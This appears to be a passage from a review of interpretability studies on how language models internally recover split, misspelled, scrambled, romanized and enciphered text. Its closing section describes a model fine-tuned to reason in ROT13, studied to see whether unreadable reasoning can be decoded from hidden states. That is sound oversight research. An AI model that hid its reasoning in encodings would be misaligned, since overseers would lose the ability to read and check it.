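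The attention test more specifically targets how the models assemble words. The researchers stopped the characters within each word from attending to one another, but left all other attention in place. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores in all three models. Blocking it from an early layer onwards also cut accuracy much more than blocking it from a late layer onwards.

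One example used the question "What is the capital of France?" split into single characters. Normally the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention among the six letters of "France" lowered this to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The leading answers were still cities, but the model had lost most of the information about which country was meant. "Paris" may have stayed in front because the question mark could still attend to each letter of "France" separately, so the letters could be partly combined there.

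This is good evidence that early attention among a word's letters helps the model identify the word. The wider claim, that the models must turn characters into their usual tokens before they can understand anything, fits Gemma's results well but is harder to reconcile with Qwen's scores.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

After a model assembles "weahter" from its pieces, the word is still misspelled. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that deal with the error. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan". In the main experiments they changed only one word.

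A feed-forward step multiplies by two matrices in turn, and a neuron is one number in the vector between them. Comparing neurons for "young" and "youneg" would mix up the effects of spelling and splitting, since "young" is one token and "youneg" is two. The researchers therefore added a control in which they split the correct word into equally many pieces, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron $n$ by its average activation $s_n$ on the three kinds of text:

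$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 0.2 on clean text, 0.7 on split text and 0.9 on typos. Its score is only 0.2, because most of its response comes from the split. The researchers called the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent of neurons "typo neurons".

Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in the last fifth. All of the models had many in the layers between. Tsuji and colleagues interpret this using earlier work by Lad and others (2024) and Elhage and others (2022), in which early layers combine tokens into words and late layers turn words back into tokens. On this reading, Gemma corrects typos as it combines tokens into words, the other models correct them near the output, and the middle layers use the wider context.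 Gemma's early typo neurons would fit with how early it recovers words.

However, the late neurons may have little to do with correcting the input. The activations are averaged over the pieces of the misspelled word and the position where the answer begins, so a neuron near the output could respond to typos only because the model's prediction of the answer is less certain.

To test whether typo neurons matter, the researchers set them to zero in Gemma 2 and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. Each entry gives accuracy on clean text, then on text with one typo.

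| Model | No change | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.91 |

Typo neurons matter more than random ones. But switching them off hurt performance on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text in all three models, so they don't form a separate spelling corrector. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also handle general features of grammar and word form.

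The researchers acknowledge that their method can't tell neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts. To try to separate the two, they compared 100 definitions that Gemma still answered correctly despite the typos with 100 that it now got wrong. In all three model sizes, more typo neurons were active between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the network when the model was right. In the two larger sizes, more were active in the earliest layers when it was wrong. This suggests that repair happens slightly after the first layers, but one group's definitions could also have been harder than the other's.

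Evidence for specialized attention heads is weaker. (An attention step has several heads, each with its own pattern of attention across the text.) The heads that changed most when a typo was present spread their attention more widely instead of focusing on particular tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, switching off these "typo heads" did more harm than switching off random heads. In the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy on misspelled text fell to 0.67 with the typo heads off and to 0.33 with random heads off. The larger model's typo heads seem less important than average, but the researchers ran the comparison only once, and a few essential heads in the random group could have had a large effect.

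### Scrambled words

Scrambling changes the order of a word's letters but keeps them all. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences in which every word was fully shuffled, such as one beginning "oJn amRh wno" ("Jon Rahm won"). It reduced the number of edits needed to recover the original by about 95 per cent. The open models they tested, including Llama-2-70B, did far worse.

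Cao and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-4, so they studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model read a dialogue and a question with three possible answers, and the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer from the state at the last token. When they scrambled the letters in only some of the words, or kept each word's first and last letters in place, the probes did better at later layers and in larger models. When they fully scrambled every word, the probes did poorly even on the 70-billion-parameter model. The pattern across its layers was more like the one for random letters, with almost no improvement at layer 20, where the probes did improve on the other versions of the text.

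These probes tested whether the model had worked out the answer, so they can't show whether it had recovered individual words. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B further on text with some scrambled words, it restored fully shuffled sentences better than the much larger Falcon-180B. The difficulty models had with scrambled text in 2023 was therefore at least partly due to too little training on it.

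In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied single words in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They chose words of at least ten letters that are normally one token and shuffled part of the inside of each, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. Their score for each layer, SemRecScore, is the cosine similarity between the state for the original word and the state at the last token of the scrambled word.

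Before the first layer, the two states were unrelated, as expected for different tokens. The score then rose through the network. It ended close to 1 for words with a quarter of their inner letters shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 for words with all of them shuffled. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the score for heavily scrambled words rose at first, then fell in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger model treats these strings as different words instead of matching them to the originals.

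The researchers also varied the context by replacing other words in the sentence with underscores. The curves for the 3-billion-parameter model changed little, even when all the other words were replaced. The researchers conclude that a word's form matters far more than its context, and that certain attention heads specialize in processing word form. More of these heads became active as the scrambling got worse, but they stayed in much the same places in the network.

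This is plausible for long words. Few English words other than "relationship" begin with "relat", end with "p" and have those letters in between, so the model can identify it with little context. The result may not carry over to short words, because a word like "form" could be correct or a typo for "from", and only the rest of the sentence can show which.

A high score also may not mean that the model has recovered the word. Because of anisotropy, a cosine near 1 is hard to interpret without comparing unrelated words from the same layer. In the last layers, the states mainly represent what comes next, and the original and scrambled words appear in the same context. If the surrounding words are underscores, the model may expect another underscore after either spelling, which would keep the score high without any recovery. The researchers found that lower scores went with larger changes in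 the model's predictions, but they checked this only for the final layer. This result supports using the score to measure how similarly the model will continue the text, but it is weaker evidence about whether the middle layers have recovered the word.

### Why base models write badly after split text

A model can recover the words it reads and still fail to write normally. Zheng and colleagues split instructions into single characters and gave them to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 wrote near-nonsense, and at most 32 per cent of their words appeared on a list of 10,000 common English words. The instruction-tuned versions wrote fluently.

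Yet the base models' replies still reflected some of the prompt's meaning. When a user who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, one model replied in misspelled words that it was glad the user enjoyed having guests at home. The problem seems to be that a base model has learned only to continue text. If a text is full of apparent spelling mistakes, the most likely continuation has mistakes too. A chat model has learned to answer well even when the user writes badly.

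To find out which part of instruction tuning causes the difference, the researchers retrained a small Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of common words in its answers.

| Training | Share of common words |
|---|---|
| Instructions and answers, with markers between them | 0.79 |
| The same, without any markers | 0.07 |
| Answers only, cut in two and separated by markers | 0.18 |

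A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout worked about as well as the usual chat markers. The prompt apparently has to mark both that the answer is a separate contribution and where it begins. Without that boundary, the model continues in the style of the split text.

Two further tests suggest that base and tuned models both recognize re-split words but mistake the unusual splits for misspellings. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a re-split word and correct any typos, the base version succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the tuned version 92.0 per cent. They then gave each version a misspelled word in ordinary tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelled. The base version was right 48.2 per cent of the time and the tuned version 55.8 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

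The first test is weaker than it looks because a model can repeat a word by joining its letters without representing its meaning. The second shows only that the models couldn't distinguish the two, which would also happen if they had detected no error in either. But the base models' misspelled answers make it more likely that they treated both as mistakes. If so, the model recovers the word and also retains some information that its form was unusual.

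### One wrong letter and one missing word

Misspelling a word often preserves the meaning better than deleting it does, but can change the tokens more. If "weather" is one token, deleting it takes one edit. Misspelling it as "weahter" replaces that token with "we", "ah" and "ter", which takes three edits (one substitution and two insertions).

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how many token edits a small change to the text causes in five families of tokenizers. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, they report that one changed character caused 2.7 to 3.7 token edits, and one deleted word caused 1.0 to 1.7. They describe the effect of a character as 4 to 10 times that of a word, but this figure compares equal rates of noise rather than single edits. At a rate of 10 per cent, a sentence of 20 words and 100 characters has ten changed characters but only two missing words.

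They then measured how much such noise changed language models' next-token predictions, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. The average change was 0.30 when the noise affected 10 per cent of characters and 0.17 when it affected 10 per cent of words. Models with different tokenizers also differed more in their responses to character noise than to missing words, presumably because each tokenizer splits a misspelled word differently.

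A comparison with CANINE supports this explanation. CANINE reads single characters, so a wrong letter changes only one of its tokens. After the same further training on sentence similarity, CANINE kept 70 per cent of its score when a tenth of the characters were wrong, while three models with ordinary tokenizers kept 49 to 55 per cent. CANINE's original training was also different, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole gap.

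Tao and colleagues found that removing a word moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far as misspelling one, even when both edits disturbed the same number of tokens. We would expect this if models undo much of the damage from a typo. The remaining letters usually identify a misspelled word, while the model can only guess a removed word from context.

### Leetspeak

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols that look similar, as in "w3ath3r". None of the studies cited here follows it through a model's layers. Tao and colleagues come closest, testing errors typical of text-scanning software, such as "1" for "l", but they measured only the models' final predictions. Responses to these errors varied across eight language models about as much as responses to random character changes did. Tsuji and colleagues inserted digits into words, as in "s5wan", but the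 digits didn't stand for letters.

Leetspeak might be easier than either. People have used it online for decades, so models have probably seen many examples and could have learned which digits replace which letters. Comparing "w3ath3r" with "w7ath2r" would test whether a model uses this convention or only the remaining letters. A tokenizer that splits off digits would probably divide both words in the same places, but only "w3ath3r" follows the convention. If a recovery score rose at an earlier layer for "w3ath3r", the model would be using the convention as well as the remaining letters.

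### How much distance remains

Yang and colleagues count "weather" as recovered if it is among the five tokens closest to the model's state at any position. The state can still contain plenty of other information, so a high recovery score doesn't mean that the model has fully restored the word.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured what is left over. They took programming problems, re-split them at random or added typos, and ran them through saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. At each layer, they subtracted the state at the end of the ordinary prompt, $x^0_\ell$, from the state at the end of each altered version $\mu$:

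$$d^{\mu}_\ell=x^{\mu}_\ell-x^{0}_\ell$$

They then calculated the length of the average difference and how much the individual differences varied around that average. Suppose three altered prompts gave differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). The average is (2, 0), which has a length of 2. All three prompts shifted the first entry by the same amount, and only the second entry varies between versions.

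Both quantities fell considerably during training, for re-split prompts and for typos, but neither reached zero, so the model had learned to treat the versions as more alike but not identical. The remaining average means that different ways of splitting a prompt push the state in a common direction. That direction could record that the text looks odd, which would fit Llama's confusion of unusual splits with misspellings, but Jain and colleagues didn't test what it represents.

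In the final layer, the average difference grew during training instead of shrinking. This growth must come from rescaling the states, because the layer the researchers call 32 differs from layer 31 only by the normalization step. It need not mean that the model restores the original form before it answers. Scale could also affect the results in the other layers, because the researchers measured absolute distances, which would fall if all hidden states became shorter. They also didn't compare these distances with the distance between two unrelated prompts.

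They also recorded each state at the end of a long prompt, not at an altered word. The results show that traces of the changes reach the end of the prompt, but not how close the state at "weahter" is to the state at "weather". The best estimate for single words still comes from Wei and colleagues, who found that lightly scrambled words nearly match their originals and fully scrambled ones don't.

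The remaining difference is enough to change what the model writes. On the programming problems, OLMo-2-7B failed more often with re-split prompts than with ordinary ones throughout its training. But after instruction tuning, it also solved a few problems from re-split prompts that it never solved from ordinary ones, even though the text was identical.

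## Experiments with romanized and transliterated text

Transliteration changes a text's script but keeps its language. Translating a Hindi sentence into English changes the words, grammar and script, so any of these could explain why the model's hidden states differ between the two sentences. Romanizing मौसम as "mausam" changes only the script and the resulting tokens.

Many people normally write in romanized text. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the Hindi "aap kaise hain" and the Telugu "meeru ela unnaru", which both mean "how are you?" and use Latin letters but no English words. Spellings also vary between romanization schemes. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) gives the example of the Russian composer's name Чайковский (Tchaikovsky), which is "Chaĭkovskii" under one scheme and "Čajkovskij" under another.

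Romanization can matter when a model reads text or when it prepares output. A user may type romanized Hindi, which the model has to understand. When the model is about to write Hindi in Devanagari, Latin spellings of the Hindi word may appear in its intermediate readouts, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains them. This is called latent romanization. It concerns how a model prepares its output, and isn't evidence that the model romanizes Devanagari as it reads.

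### Latin spellings before native-script answers

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for latent romanization in versions of Llama-2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, all trained mostly on English. They used the same kinds of translation, repetition and gap-filling tasks as Wendler and colleagues, with answers in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian or Chinese, each in its own script. They romanized the correct answers and used the logit lens to search the last ten layers for pieces of the romanized words. When Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi, "w" and "aza", from "darwaza", occasionally appeared between layers 20 and 29 of 32.

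A layer counted as showing romanization at a given step if any matching piece had a probability above 10 per cent. The share of such steps is the latent fraction:

$$F_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r^{(i)}_{\ell,t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model writes for word $i$, and $r$ is 1 if layer $\ell$ shows a romanized piece at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the layer shows a romanized piece at one of four steps for one word and at both steps for another, the latent fraction is (0.25 + 1)/2, or about 0.63.

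Romanized pieces appeared infrequently in the last six or seven layers for every language except Chinese. In most languages, the latent fraction was at most 0.01 when the model wrote a word's first token and at most 0.2 when it wrote the last. Saji and colleagues suggest that the model is still choosing a word at the first token and has mostly decided by the last. They also found more romanization when the model only had to repeat a word. Both results suggest that latent romanization is more involved in spelling a chosen word than in finding its meaning.

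Some of the matches could be accidental. Between the first and last tokens, any run of letters from the romanized word counts as a match, and "darwaza" has 26 different runs, including single letters. Searching for pieces of an unrelated word would show how often matches occur by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the increase from the first token to the last, because fewer strings count at the last token (only the word's endings) than at the first (its beginnings, with and without a space in front).

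English words usually appear in the readouts at earlier layers than romanized words do. When Llama-2-13B translated "door" into Arabic, the readouts at the start of the word showed "door" or "gate" through most of the upper half of the network. The Arabic word appeared in Latin letters, as "Bab", only around layer 36 of 40, just before the final output.

The researchers also asked for the translations in Latin letters. The romanized answers appeared one or two layers earlier than the native-script answers, which in Gemma 2 9B appeared only from about layer 40 of 42. They take this as further evidence that romanization links concepts to native-script output. But the readouts are already full of English, so switching to other Latin tokens may simply be a smaller change than switching to Malayalam ones. For the Malayalam word for "flower", the early readouts included "push" (from "pushpam")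 and "poo", which are also English words.

Saji and colleagues attribute the absence of romanization in Chinese to its logographic script, whose characters don't spell out sounds, and to the large amount of Chinese training text. It may also be absent because common Chinese words are often a single token, and romanization was almost absent at the first token of words in the other languages too. The spelling scheme could also matter, since a search for "huā" (flower) would miss "hua".

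### Transliterating Malayalam into five scripts

Transliteration is a stricter test than translation because the English word doesn't help. A model converting the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari must still produce the Malayalam word, "kaduva", in different letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models convert about 130 Malayalam words into Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. In one example from Llama-2-13B, the Latin-letter fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in the upper half of the network before the Devanagari.

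They used the same latent fraction, again over the last ten layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, romanized pieces appeared for all five target scripts, and the fraction was consistently higher than Saji and colleagues had found for translation, repetition and gap-filling. The researchers found the same pattern with Greek source words, and in Llama-3.1-70B and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a family of models designed to be multilingual. Latent romanization therefore isn't limited to older, English-dominated models.

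Gurgurov and colleagues treat these readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as causal evidence. A direct test would remove the directions for "ka", "adu" and "va" and check whether the model can still write the word in Devanagari. If it could, the romanized spellings would be a by-product.

### Where the scripts separate

Gurgurov and colleagues also compared 900 sentences in native and romanized Hindi, and in native and romanized Arabic. At each layer, they averaged each sentence's hidden states, trained a probe to identify the script, and measured the cosine similarity between the two versions. They also calculated the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread within them. A common form is

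$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{native}}-\mu_{\text{Latin}}\|^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{native}}+\sigma^2_{\text{Latin}}}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average state and $\sigma^2$ its variance. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 2, the ratio is 4.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scripts seemed to separate mainly in the later layers by all three measures. The probe's accuracy rose from near chance to nearly perfect, similarity fell, and the Fisher ratio peaked late. This makes sense, since a model has to continue romanized text in Latin letters.

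The probe's low accuracy in early layers is surprising, though, because Devanagari and Latin text share almost no tokens, so the probe should be able to identify the script even from the embeddings. As with the language probe on Sarvam, regularization could have hidden a real difference, especially if Llama's early states are short vectors. In Aya Expanse, the probe was accurate at most layers. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, but such different tokens would also produce high accuracy throughout. The late peak in the Fisher ratio, which the Aya models share, is better evidence of growing separation than the probe's accuracy.

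### Changing the output script

To test whether the difference between scripts affects the output, Gurgurov and colleagues added the average difference between native-script and Latin-script states at every layer while the model answered a question. At moderate strength, this usually switched the script of the answer. For example, when asked in Devanagari how to improve time management, Llama-3.1-8B answered in romanized Hindi.

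The researchers then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tried the result on other languages. The vector towards Latin worked on most of the other scripts they tested, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. The opposite vector had no single target script, and sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. They conclude that the vector encodes a rough contrast between Latin and all other scripts.

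They also found attention heads that affect the choice of script. Using pairs of native and romanized prompts, they copied the output of one head at a time from one version to the other and measured the change in

$$m=\log\sum_{v\in\text{native}}e^{s_v}-\log\sum_{v\in\text{Latin}}e^{s_v}$$

where $s_v$ is the score of token $v$. This is the logarithm of the odds that the next token is in the native script. An increase of 2 multiplies those odds by about 7.4, and an increase of 0.3 by only 1.35. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads between layers 20 and 30 had large effects when copied from the native version, while no head had a large effect in the other direction.

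The table shows how often copying the five strongest heads switched the script in answers to 70 new Hindi prompts.

| Direction | First token only | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Five random heads never switched the script, and neither did the strongest three on their own. The model therefore seems to set the script continuously as it generates text. Heads found using Hindi or Arabic also worked on most of the other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese, although the effect was weaker in larger models.

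Gurgurov and colleagues describe Latin script as the models' default. The best evidence is that switching off ten of these heads changed 20 per cent of answers to native-script prompts into Latin letters, but never changed answers to romanized prompts into native script. The other 80 per cent of answers to native-script prompts stayed in native script, so the default is weak. Evidence for a Latin-script default in translation is also limited.

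Some of the interventions also changed the language. For Hindi and Arabic, the researchers used a program that can recognize romanized text, but for the other languages they checked only which characters appeared, so an answer in English would count as a successful switch to Latin script. In one example, a request for a short story in Marathi, which, like Hindi, is written in Devanagari, produced a Hindi story in Latin letters. A Russian poem switched to Latin letters but stayed in Russian. Script and language are partly separable here, but the success rates don't show how often the language stayed the same.

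### The same word or sentence in both scripts

Saji and colleagues used activation patching in Gemma 2 9B to test whether the model represents romanized and native-script input in the same way. They took the hidden states for a Hindi word from a prompt for translating it into Italian, with the Hindi written in either Devanagari or Latin letters. They then put those states into a prompt for translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. If the patch worked, the model would write the Italian translation of the Hindi word.

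Both versions worked about equally well at every layer. The researchers compared the two curves using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it stayed below 0.01. For scale, the divergence between an 80/20 per cent split and a 75/25 per cent split is about 0.007. This is good evidence that later layers can use either version in much the same way, at least for common words in a spelling that people use, but it doesn't show that the states themselves are the same.

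*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* reaches a very different conclusion. In this 2026 study, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues looked for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that are active mainly for one or a few languages, first with every language in its native script and then with every language romanized. They compared the two sets, $A$ and $B$, using Jaccard similarity:

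$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap between neurons was highest around layer 9 of 16, at about 0.3, the score for two sets of 100 neurons with 46 in common. The overlap between features was low throughout. In Llama-3-8B, the overall score was about 0.25, compared with 0.60 when the researchers shuffled the word order instead. Romanized text also had almost no overlap with English. The researchers conclude that models process different scripts in separate subspaces.

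The method does not support so strong a conclusion. Selecting language-specific neurons excludes any neuron that responds to a concept such as weather in every language, and it makes low overlap with English likely. Once every language is written in Latin letters, a neuron that responds to Devanagari can no longer identify Hindi. The results show that many language-specific neurons depend on script, but not that meanings are represented separately.

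Verma and colleagues argue that the models understand romanized text, so a lack of training can't explain the low overlap. Their translation tests support this for Russian but not for most of the other languages. The table shows how closely translations into English matched reference translations, and higher scores are better.

| Source language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
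|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Part of the loss may come from how the text was romanized. Verma and colleagues used an automatic converter. Letter-by-letter schemes can produce spellings that few people type, such as "mausama" instead of "mausam". Saji and colleagues used a method that imitates how native speakers write.

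Replacing neurons' activity on Hindi text with their average activity on English text affected Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B differently. In Llama, replacing the activity of neurons found only with native script multiplied perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) by 7.7, so these neurons clearly matter for writing Hindi. Replacing the activity of neurons found with both scripts raised Llama's perplexity by only 6 per cent, but the same change more than doubled perplexity in Gemma.

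### Serbian, a language with two scripts

Serbian avoids the problem of unnatural spellings because its speakers regularly use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert between them almost perfectly. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences. For five sizes of Gemma 3, Karne calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets of all sparse-autoencoder features active at the last token, not just the language-specific ones.

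| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The overlap between scripts grew with model size while the overlap between unrelated sentences shrank, so larger models matched the two versions of a sentence more selectively. Karne also reports that changing the script altered the features less than paraphrasing did, but this is true only on average and only in models with at least 4 billion parameters.

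Memorized sentence pairs are unlikely to explain this similarity. Training text would rarely contain both a sentence in one script and a paraphrase of it in the other, yet such pairs had an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. But even in the largest model, over a third of the features active for either version were active for only one. The results are also averages over three or four layers per model, so they don't show at what depth the representations of the two scripts become similar.

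Karne's results and those of Verma and colleagues are compatible if a model has many meaning features that work in both scripts, as well as language-specific features that depend on the script. Serbian may also be an unusually easy case, since models have probably seen plenty of it in both scripts. Running both methods on Serbian, layer by layer, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of features.

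### Is romanization a bridge?

Saji and colleagues describe romanization as a bridge between language-neutral concepts and native-script output. The readouts are consistent with this, but there are other explanations.

One possibility is that the logit lens just labels the state with the nearest Latin token. The state might represent a word's sound, for example, rather than its Latin spelling. Models do learn about sound from text. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a linear probe on Llama 3.2's token embeddings predicted the correct sounds for about 96 per cent of single-token words, compared with 42 per cent for random embeddings. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) found information about sound most clearly between 20 and 60 per cent of the way through several models, well before romanized spellings usually appear.

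In an example from Saji and colleagues, the readouts seem to follow spelling rather than pronunciation. As Llama-2-13B wrote the Greek word for "love", αγάπη, the readouts included "ape", "pe" and "e". These match the traditional transliteration "agape", while the modern pronunciation is closer to "agapi". But "agape" is also an English word, so the model could have learned that spelling from English text. Greek words with no English form would make a better test.

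*RomanSetu* (2024) found that romanized text had a higher cosine similarity to English than native-script text did, but shared Latin letters and tokens could cause some of that difference. It also found that native script needed at least twice as many tokens, so romanized text may be easier to process even if it doesn't help the model connect the language to English.

Another explanation is that models learn the link between scripts from romanized text in their training data. How much of this text they see is unclear. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) reports that large multilingual web collections mostly leave it out, partly because programs that sort pages by language often can't identify it confidently. This may be changing, as *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes producing romanized training text in 12 Indian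 languages. If exposure to romanized text causes latent romanization, models trained on such data should show more of it. Neither *RomanLens* nor *The Latin Substrate* varied the training text, so neither could test this.

The evidence is weakest for a bridge on the input side. Models tend to answer less accurately when a question and the text a fact comes from use different scripts, which should matter little if models automatically matched names across scripts. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found 13 per cent lower accuracy when the two languages didn't share a script. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), a test of whether models can use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another, Gemini 2.0 Pro also did much better between languages with the same script. Its lowest score was 23.5, from Portuguese to Japanese, and its highest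 was 100, from German to Indonesian. However, knowledge from Hindi transferred well to several languages written in Latin letters.

Names seem to be a large part of the difficulty. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* reports that starting a model's English reasoning with the name in its original language improved accuracy most on questions that crossed scripts. Teaching the model to consider different transliterations also narrowed the gap between scripts significantly. The models apparently had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't reliably connect a name in one script with the same name in another.

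## Experiments with ciphers, Base64 and other encodings

A systematic encoding preserves much less of a word's spelling than a typo does. "Weahter" still has all the letters of "weather", five of them in the right place. ROT13 replaces every letter, turning the word into "jrngure". To understand it, a model must either have learned the mapping in training or work it out from the prompt.

Models can often decode enciphered or encoded text by writing out the plaintext. It is less clear whether their hidden states contain the text's meaning before they write anything, and few experiments address this.

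### What an encoding leaves intact

ROT13 numbers the letters from 0 to 25 and replaces letter $c$ with $(c+13) \bmod 26$, so w (22) becomes j (9). It always replaces a given letter with the same letter, so the encoded word keeps its length and its pattern of repeated letters. For example, both e's in "weather" become r. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters, so "weather" becomes 77 65 61 74 68 65 72, and e is always 65.

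Base64 is less regular than ROT13 or hexadecimal, which give each letter a fixed code. It turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the code for a letter depends on its place in the group and on its neighbours. For example, "weather" becomes "d2VhdGhlcg==", but with a space in front it becomes "IHdlYXRoZXI=". A model therefore can't learn one code per letter.

All three are public standards, and a model has probably seen examples of them in training, but it can't have seen a newly invented cipher. There are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so the prompt has to supply either the key or enough text to infer it. Some ciphers, such as those in *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), swap whole tokens instead of letters, so their output consists of familiar tokens with the wrong meanings.

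### Decoding in the answer or within a single pass

A correct answer to an encoded question doesn't show where the model decoded it. The model can first write the question out in English and then answer that translation. Recovering the meaning within a single pass is harder, because the layers have to do it before the model produces its next token.

It is hard to tell from the output whether a model decoded a question internally or remembered it from training. In *CryptoX*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) took questions from existing benchmarks, encoded some of the words in Morse code or emoji, and included the code table in the prompt. One question asked which of four songs was a top-ten hit for the rock band The Police. A model decoded the question into different wording but answered it correctly. In another version of the task, it answered correctly without writing out the decoding. The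 researchers take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model may have known the question from training, but the same thing would happen if the model had decoded the words internally.

Writing the plaintext down seems to help. The stronger models generally did better when they decoded the question in one turn and answered it in the next than when they did both at once.

### A model fine-tuned to reason in ROT13

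The most detailed layer-by-layer evidence comes from a model that learned to write in ROT13. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) investigated whether they could recover those steps from the model's hidden states if the text were unreadable.

They first tried prompting open-weight models to reason in ROT13. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models couldn't do so legibly, even when they were asked only for the capital of Hawaii and the prompt explained the letter mapping. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but its weights aren't public.

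The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has 80 layers, on about 85,500 examples. They made these examples by collecting the model's responses to ordinary chat prompts and converting the reasoning in each response to ROT13, while leaving the final answer in English. Because fine-tuning created the ability that the study examines, the results don't show that an ordinary model has it.

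The test had 50 multi-step questions about state capitals. In one, the model had to identify the first American woman in space (Sally Ride), then her home state (California), then its capital (Sacramento). The model answered 72 per cent correctly.

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens at each point in the encoded reasoning and measured the probability of the English translation of the word the model was completing. This probability was low at layer 40, halfway through the network, peaked around layer 58, at a relative depth of about 0.73, and then fell. The fall makes sense because the last layers have to produce fragments of ROT13. Llama-2 showed a similar pattern when it translated into Chinese, with English more probable than Chinese in the readouts until a relative depth of about 0.88.

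Fang and Marks conclude that the intermediate layers stay anchored specifically to English. Their printed examples mostly support this, but the layer-40 readouts also include the Chinese words for "so" and "answer" where those words fit the text.

These readouts show how the model prepares encoded output. The questions were in plain English, so the experiment doesn't test how a model reads a ROT13 prompt.

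A second measurement found shared content much earlier. The researchers took the model's state at the end of a plain-English name, such as "Sally Ride", and subtracted its state for random words:

$$u_\ell = x_\ell(\text{Sally Ride}) - \bar{x}_\ell(\text{random words})$$

They then calculated the cosine similarity between $u_\ell$ and each hidden state in the encoded reasoning. Similarity was highest where the reasoning mentioned that person or state. The advantage over a random control was greatest around layer 20 (relative depth 0.25) and declined slowly after that.

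The English words are easiest to read at layer 58, but the concepts are detectable long before that. This gap is consistent with the logit lens working less well at earlier layers, which is partly why Gurgurov and colleagues used it only on the last ten layers. The similarity result is better evidence of shared meaning because it compares encoded text directly with plain text and doesn't use the output matrix.

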